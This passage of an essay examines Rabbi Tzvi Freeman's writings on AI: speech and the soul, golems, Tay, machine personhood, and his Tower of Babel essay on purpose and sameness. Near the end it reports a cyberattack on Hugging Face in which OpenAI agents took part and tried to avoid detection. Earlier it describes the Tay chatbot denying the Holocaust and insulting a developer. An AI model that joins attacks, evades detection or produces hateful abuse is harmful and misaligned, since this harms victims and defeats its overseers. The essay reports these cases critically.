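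Freeman shares Rubin's main idea. He cites the same translation by Onkelos, notes that Hebrew calls the human being a speaker and not an "understander", and denies that people are "parrots that have been taught language". Rubin emphasizes that speech expresses the speaker's inner self, while Freeman emphasizes that it opens that self to someone else. They also differ on how the body relates to the soul. Rubin reads Shneur Zalman as holding that the two start out unrelated in humans, a view he compares to Descartes's, although he thinks language overcomes the gap. Freeman's consciousness essay calls dualism foreign to traditional Judaism.

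Freeman treats the source of speech as decisive, but nobody can hear that source. We know that a parrot is imitating because it can't carry on a conversation, but an LLM can. Training doesn't distinguish LLMs from people either, because children also learn to speak from others. Freeman could reasonably point to the deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language and developed a new sign language among themselves in the late 1970s and 1980s. People evidently bring something of their own to language, whereas LLMs began with a vast store of human writing. But this difference in how humans and machines acquire language can't show that one has a soul and the other doesn't.

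Jewish stories about golems, artificial beings made from earth, sharpen the problem. Reconstructing Judaism's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem* recalls that the legendary golem of Prague could think, plan and act but could not speak, as an LLM can. New Kabbalah's *How to Create a Golem* describes a tradition in which a human creator might make a golem that could speak and would therefore have a soul and be in the image of God, like Adam. The mystics thought this required the ten *sefirot*, the divine powers that shape both the soul and the world, as well as speech. Freeman could reply that chatbots are not trained with the *sefirot*.

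In the "Five Voices" essay, Freeman bases his case for human distinctiveness on language. He cites the Genesis verse in which God breathes life into Adam when discussing human nature there. Neither of his two signed essays on AI appeals to the divine image.

### Tay and the question of "an us"

Chabad.org published writing about chatbots years before LLMs became popular. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a bot that imitated a 19-year-old woman and learned from the people who talked to it. Ingram (2016) reported that Tay denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and blamed a coordinated effort by some users.

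The site's unsigned essay on the episode, *Artificial Intelligence, Tay & the Tree*, may be Freeman's. A reader's comment below it addresses "Rabbi Freeman", but that does not confirm he wrote it. In *Judaism and Artificial Intelligence*, the editors introduce the piece by asking whether AI is "a he, a she, an it, or an us", and the writer answers "an us".

Freeman's main image is the biblical phrase "man is a tree of the field". He writes that trees have no central brain but sense and respond through a network of roots and cells. In his account, people became more like trees as they settled, built cities and came to depend on one another's work, and the internet is the latest extension of that network. He therefore sees any intelligence that appears in a machine as an "emergent quality of human communication and collaboration", and proposes calling it "emergent intelligence". If machines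 ever became conscious, he argues, their consciousness would also grow out of humanity's collective consciousness, which comes from a transcendent one.

Freeman compares the chatbot Tay to terrorist networks, which also have no center and spread through shared belief. He concludes that whoever speaks loudest online will represent humanity, so people with a hopeful vision should speak up with equal passion. He mentions the Tree of Knowledge only at the end, where he says that by speaking up, people can turn the Tree of Knowledge they have built into a Tree of Life.

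The writer is right that Tay's abuse had human sources, but "us" is too broad an answer to who was responsible. Particular users provoked the bot, and Microsoft chose to let it learn from strangers in public. eWeek noted that some of the offensive remarks were not copied from users, so Microsoft's design mattered too. The writer also asks whether an essay or a dialogue thinks for itself, expecting the answer to be no. But an essay, like Freeman's graph, can't reply to anyone. And a mind that grew out of other people's words could still be a separate mind, as a child's is.

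### Doubt, personhood and the thinker behind the brain

Rabbi Mois Navon, an Israeli engineer who writes on Jewish ethics and AI, argues that if there is reasonable doubt about whether a machine is conscious, Jewish law would require us to treat it as a person. Jewish law often takes the stricter side when a serious prohibition may apply, and mistaking a person for a tool would be a grave error.

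Freeman has not answered Navon, but his writing suggests two replies. The first is that a doubt needs grounds, and he sees no reason to believe that chatbots feel or understand anything. This reply works only while the evidence stays as he describes it, and his consciousness essay leaves open which physical structures might support a mind. The better reply comes from the "Five Voices" essay, in which a rabbit is fully alive and has its own will but is not a person, because it lacks the capacity for language. A conscious machine without that capacity might deserve only the protection from cruelty that Jewish law gives to animals. Navon could answer that a conscious being able to plead its own case is very unlike a rabbit, and that its pleading is a reason to suspect it has the capacity for language.

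Rabbi Michael Abraham, an Israeli Talmud scholar trained in physics, separates thinking from the brain. In his view, a person thinks with a brain much as they walk with legs, so a computer that copied everything a brain does would have the instrument but not necessarily anyone using it. Freeman could draw a firmer conclusion from this than from his graph, because no performance by a computer could show that there was a thinker behind it.

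Adopting Abraham's distinction would create serious problems for Freeman. A thinker who uses the brain as an instrument looks very much like the ghost in the machine that Freeman rejects, and the distinction does not by itself rule out a thinker that uses silicon. To stay consistent, Freeman would probably have to reply that thinking and brain activity are one event, as the Rebbe's letter to Dr. Elkana implies. He would then need more than his brief remark about integrated structures to explain why electrical activity in a brain expresses a mind when electrical activity in a chip does not.

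## Technology, human difference and creative work in the Tower of Babel essay

Freeman explains how LLMs work so that readers can use them with a purpose, and his example of technology without a purpose is the Tower of Babel in Genesis. In that story, everyone on earth speaks the same language. People settle in a valley, learn to bake bricks, and begin building a city and a tower that will reach the sky, hoping to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God confuses their language and scatters them. What they did wrong is unclear from Genesis, and Freeman offers an explanation in *Is AI the New Tower of Babel*.

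### Bricks without a purpose

Freeman suggests that the builders had no idea what the tower was for. Bricks were new, and many together made something that no one could have guessed from a single brick. This impressed the builders so much that they kept piling them up. They wanted fame, which Freeman, paraphrasing Isserles, calls the ambition of people who see no purpose in life. He concludes that anyone who uses technology without a purpose becomes its slave.

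Freeman supports this with a rabbinic story. When a worker fell from the tower and died, nobody paid attention, but when a brick fell, the builders sat down and wept over how long they would wait for another. Freeman comments that people had invented a technology, and now it was reinventing them. He sees the same reversal in the factories of the Industrial Revolution, in communism and fascism, and in the algorithms of daily life.

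Lack of purpose does not explain these cases very well. The builders also feared being scattered, a motive that appears in Freeman's translation but not in his explanation. Communist and fascist leaders had sweeping purposes and sacrificed people to them. Even the story of the brick has another explanation. Polonetsky and Tene (2026), in *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, note that hauling a brick to the top took a year, so a brick was harder to replace than a man. Builders putting up homes at that height would have faced the same delay and the same temptation to value a brick above a man.

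### Efficiency and difference

Freeman's argument about efficiency is stronger. People develop technology for their own convenience, but it works best when everything is predictable, and human variety creates special cases and more room for error. If all bricklayers were identical, their bricks would be too, and the tower would go up faster. Whoever runs a large system therefore has a reason to treat people as if they were identical. Freeman finds the value of each life in what makes it different, so he thinks a system that removes the differences makes people replaceable.

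He contrasts this with a Talmudic blessing. On seeing a huge crowd of Jews, a person blesses God as the one who knows all secrets, because no two of their minds or faces are alike. Freeman does not include the story that follows in the Talmud. In it, the sage Ben Zoma sees a crowd on the Temple Mount and remarks that Adam had to plow, sow, reap and bake before he could eat bread, whereas he himself wakes up to find it all done for him. Ben Zoma depends on other people to do things he does not do, which is close to what Freeman later says about collaboration.

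Freeman is less convincing when he turns to genetics. He credits art, music, love and self-worth to the 0.1 percent of DNA that differs between two average people. Identical twins share almost all of that 0.1 percent, yet each is irreplaceable. Basing human worth on difference also seems to imply that a very ordinary person is worth less. The Mishnah avoids this problem by comparing God to someone minting coins, which gives what people share as much weight as what separates them. A human minter stamps many identical coins with one die, but God stamps everyone with the die of Adam and no two people are alike.

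Recommendation algorithms are Freeman's main modern example. Companies promise a customized experience, but he thinks real customization takes too much work, so they find it easier to change users to fit the type their data suggests. He quotes a writer who kept getting lullaby recommendations from Spotify because one had put a child to sleep for a couple of weeks. Companies sell users' attention to advertisers, and Freeman blames this arrangement for polarization, depression and harm to adolescents. He states this causal link as fact, though researchers still dispute it.

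A brick mold shows the pressure toward sameness more clearly than software does. A music service can give every user a different list at almost no extra cost, and it predicts better when it detects more of the differences between users. But individual choices can improve while the overall result becomes more uniform. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* supports Freeman's fear better than his own example does. In that study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from an LLM. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories also resembled one another more, even though none of the writers was trying to sound like the others.

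### A common language again

Freeman calls language the technology behind all the others because it joins many minds into one network. God could therefore stop the tower just by confusing the builders' language. Freeman thinks LLMs may have restored the power to collaborate that people lost at Babel, and he repeats God's remark that nothing they propose will be out of their reach. In Genesis God gives this as a reason to intervene, but Freeman treats it as a promise, provided that people build with a good purpose this time.

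Freeman does not explain how LLMs restore a common language. The obvious answer is translation, which his later essay *Human Language Intelligence and Torah* complicates in two ways. It says that all languages share a fundamental syntax, which would mean that people never entirely lost their common language. It also says that each language has meanings nobody can translate, so machine translation will lose some of what he values. His argument about efficiency also raises the possibility that billions of people writing through a handful of models will end up with one language in the sense that worried him.

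Freeman writes that perhaps the dispersion was not a punishment. God may have admired the builders but wanted people to appreciate thousands of languages and cultures before they came back together to build. Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, whom Polonetsky and Tene cite, also saw the spread of nations and languages as part of God's design, but he valued plurality as a lasting barrier to empire, while Freeman expects it to lead to reunion. Freeman is wise to say "perhaps", since the Mishnah denies the generation of the dispersion any share in the world to come.

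Freeman hopes for this reunion in fields such as medicine, environmental science and urban planning, where specialists working apart can't see the whole problem. He reports that LLMs have already brought previously inconceivable advances in these fields, but he names no project, so readers can't check the claim.

Freeman advises people to ask, before using any tool, what they want to achieve and what unique value it will give the world. He calls this a "Moshiach mindset", the conviction that the world is good, even divine, and worth our investment. For Freeman, the final repair of Babel will be the Temple that Moshiach builds in Jerusalem, which will show each person a purpose. He asks readers to add a stone to it in everything they do. Though he doesn't point this out, the image suits his argument because natural stones all differ, and the builders of Babel used molded bricks instead.

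The first Temple is an awkward precedent. According to the Book of Kings, Solomon conscripted thirty thousand Israelites to work on it, and after his death the northern tribes rebelled against the burdens he had put on them. Solomon could have answered both of Freeman's questions well, since neither is about how a project affects the people who carry it out. Freeman does care about this, as he praises projects in which each person makes a valued contribution of their own, and he could easily add a third question about it.

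### The podcast that nobody made

As an example of using LLMs without a purpose, Freeman describes someone who drops a difficult kabbalistic text into a free app and gets back a podcast, complete with umms and coughs. The app is probably Google's NotebookLM, which had gained this feature a few weeks earlier. The delighted user calls Mom to come and hear the podcast. "Of course, you made nothing," Freeman writes, and in his account the app has also flattened the text.

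Freeman says the podcast smooths away the bumps and swerves of a Talmudic discussion, which open up new lines of thought for a student. In the kabbalistic text, he says, the distinctive ideas blend into the message that all religions are the same. This is plausible for a system that learned from what people usually write, since far more people have written about spirituality in general than about Kabbalah. But Freeman quotes no output, and a user who wants the difficulties can ask the model to restore them.

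Human teachers simplify texts too, and Freeman himself writes very short daily meditations on the Rebbe's teachings. But he had to understand the teachings to shorten them, and he can defend what he left out, while the app's user may never have read the original. Freeman returns to this concern in *Learning To Think*, a Homesick for Lubavitch podcast interview about what it means for a Hasid to think through Hasidic ideas independently, and the risks of doing so.

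"You made nothing" is too strong as a general rule, though it is fair to someone who uploads a file and presses a button. Photographers also press a button, and we credit them for choosing where to point the camera and which picture to keep. Chabad.org illustrated the Babel essay with pictures captioned "Created using AI". By Freeman's standard, nobody at the site made them, but somebody chose them to help readers, and he seems to care more about that kind of purpose than about who produced what.

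### What only a human being can provide

Freeman wants the app's user to ask what they are giving the world that "only a human being can provide". Doshi and Hauser's experiment makes "original ideas", the answer many readers would have given in October 2024, harder to defend, because the ideas that raised readers' ratings of the stories came from an LLM.

The resemblance among those stories suggests a better answer, which is that each person brings a point of view nobody else has, while a model that advises many writers tends to give them similar ideas. This fits Freeman's argument about difference. But he gives no reason why machines should remain unable to produce variety, and developers could try to train models that offer a wider range of ideas.

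A writer in Jewish Vues warns that any definition of humanity based on a function, such as speech or consciousness, may fail as technology advances, and appeals to the divine image instead. The warning applies to Freeman, who defines human beings by their capacity for language.

Freeman could defend human work more safely by arguing that some of it is valuable because of who does it. His second question is about the unique value of an achievement, and a new medicine is valuable whoever thought of it. But a daughter's eulogy for her father does not lose its worth because a machine could write a more polished one. The same is true of Torah study if its purpose is to change the student. No new model could overturn this defense, but Freeman would have to stop suggesting that human work matters because machines can't match it.

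### The watchtower and the wall

In Freeman's account, sameness is a side effect of efficiency, but the Netziv, Rabbi Naftali Tzvi Yehuda Berlin, who headed the Volozhin yeshiva in the nineteenth century, thought the builders wanted it. According to Rabbi Max Hollander's summary of his reading in *The New Tower of Babel*, the people sincerely wanted unity after the Flood, but army chiefs came to use the tower to watch who entered and left the city, for fear that people would abandon its philosophy. Rabbi Yair Hoffman, in *The Netziv’s Warning About ChatGPT and AI’s Future*, sees a parallel in the few companies and governments that could use AI to shape what billions of people see and think.

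One of Hoffman's readers objected that Genesis describes no coercion, and that ChatGPT gives different people different answers. The reader is right about Genesis, although the builders' fear of being scattered gives the Netziv a starting point for his reading. The second objection overlooks how much control a single company has over how its chatbot answers everyone. If the Netziv is right, the builders already had a purpose, so asking them about it would not have helped, and someone would have had to limit their power instead.

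Pope Leo XIV made Babel a central image of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Like Freeman, he contrasts the tower with a building project in Jerusalem, but he chooses the city wall that Nehemiah rebuilt. As Polonetsky and Tene explain, each family took responsibility for its own section. The wall therefore offers a model for dividing authority, which Freeman's Temple does not. Polonetsky and Tene worry that two governments and about half a dozen companies hold most of the computing power, money and talent behind advanced AI. They welcome differences between countries' AI rules as a safeguard. They cite a Talmudic rule that acquits a defendant in a capital case if the judges unanimously find him guilty, presumably because judges who all agree have stopped thinking.

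In one rabbinic story about the confusion of languages, a builder asks for an axe, gets a shovel and attacks his partner. Polonetsky and Tene fear that AI will bring a similar confusion by producing institutions that work efficiently but that nobody understands. This complicates Freeman's hopes for medicine and urban planning. He praises people who know the limitations of their models, but they can act on that knowledge only while they can still check the results.

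### How much individual purpose can do

Freeman partly concedes that commercial incentives overpower good intentions. He blames much of the abuse of technology on a "fiduciary infrastructure", apparently meaning companies' duty to put their investors first, which he says governments have ignored or perhaps helped create. He then tells readers that a large part is still up to them. But by his own description, social media users are neither masters nor customers. Someone who opens an app with a clear purpose still gets a feed that its owners built to sell advertising. His questions would achieve more if the people who design, fund or regulate such products asked them, and some of his readers do work in technology.

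Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, complains more broadly that Jewish discussion of AI, in his experience, dwells on what makes us human and on practical uses, and neglects the duty to make the technology safe. He points to a July 2026 cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face, in which 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents took part and tried to avoid detection. The criticism fits the Babel essay. When Freeman warns that technology can enslave us, he means that people become obsessed with it, not that an AI system might act against its user's wishes, a risk that a clear purpose does not protect anyone from.

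The complaint is too sweeping as a description of Jewish discussion in general. Hoffman had already written about auditing AI systems and containing dangerous ones. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) quotes Rabbi Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis, who at a gathering on faith and AI compared AI to the Tree of Knowledge and warned against "knowledge without guardrails". Freeman's essay also contains a religious argument for safety, since a company that puts a product launch ahead of its users' lives is acting like the builders who mourned the brick and ignored the worker. But he doesn't discuss testing, regulation or other ways to prevent harm.

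Some Haredi rabbis, who lead strictly traditional Orthodox communities, want to keep AI out of those communities altogether. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, describes a January meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where rabbis planned a communal fast and discussed how to remove AI from schools and homes. They argued that Torah study requires *ameilut*, or toil, which a machine can't do for a student. In May the head of the Satmar Hasidic dynasty told followers to avoid phones that come with AI apps, mainly because they give access to impure material.

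Freeman's complaint about the podcast app closely resembles the argument about toil. He disagrees with the rabbis about the remedy because he trusts individuals to tell a good use from a bad one. The rabbis' approach makes more allowance for how hard it is to resist a product alone, but it also rules out the medical and scientific work that Freeman admires. It may also fail, since other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban, and the journalist Louis Keene told Byron that a rabbi's strictness makes no difference if nobody follows the rule. Freeman's two questions are easier to ignore than a ban because no community enforces them.
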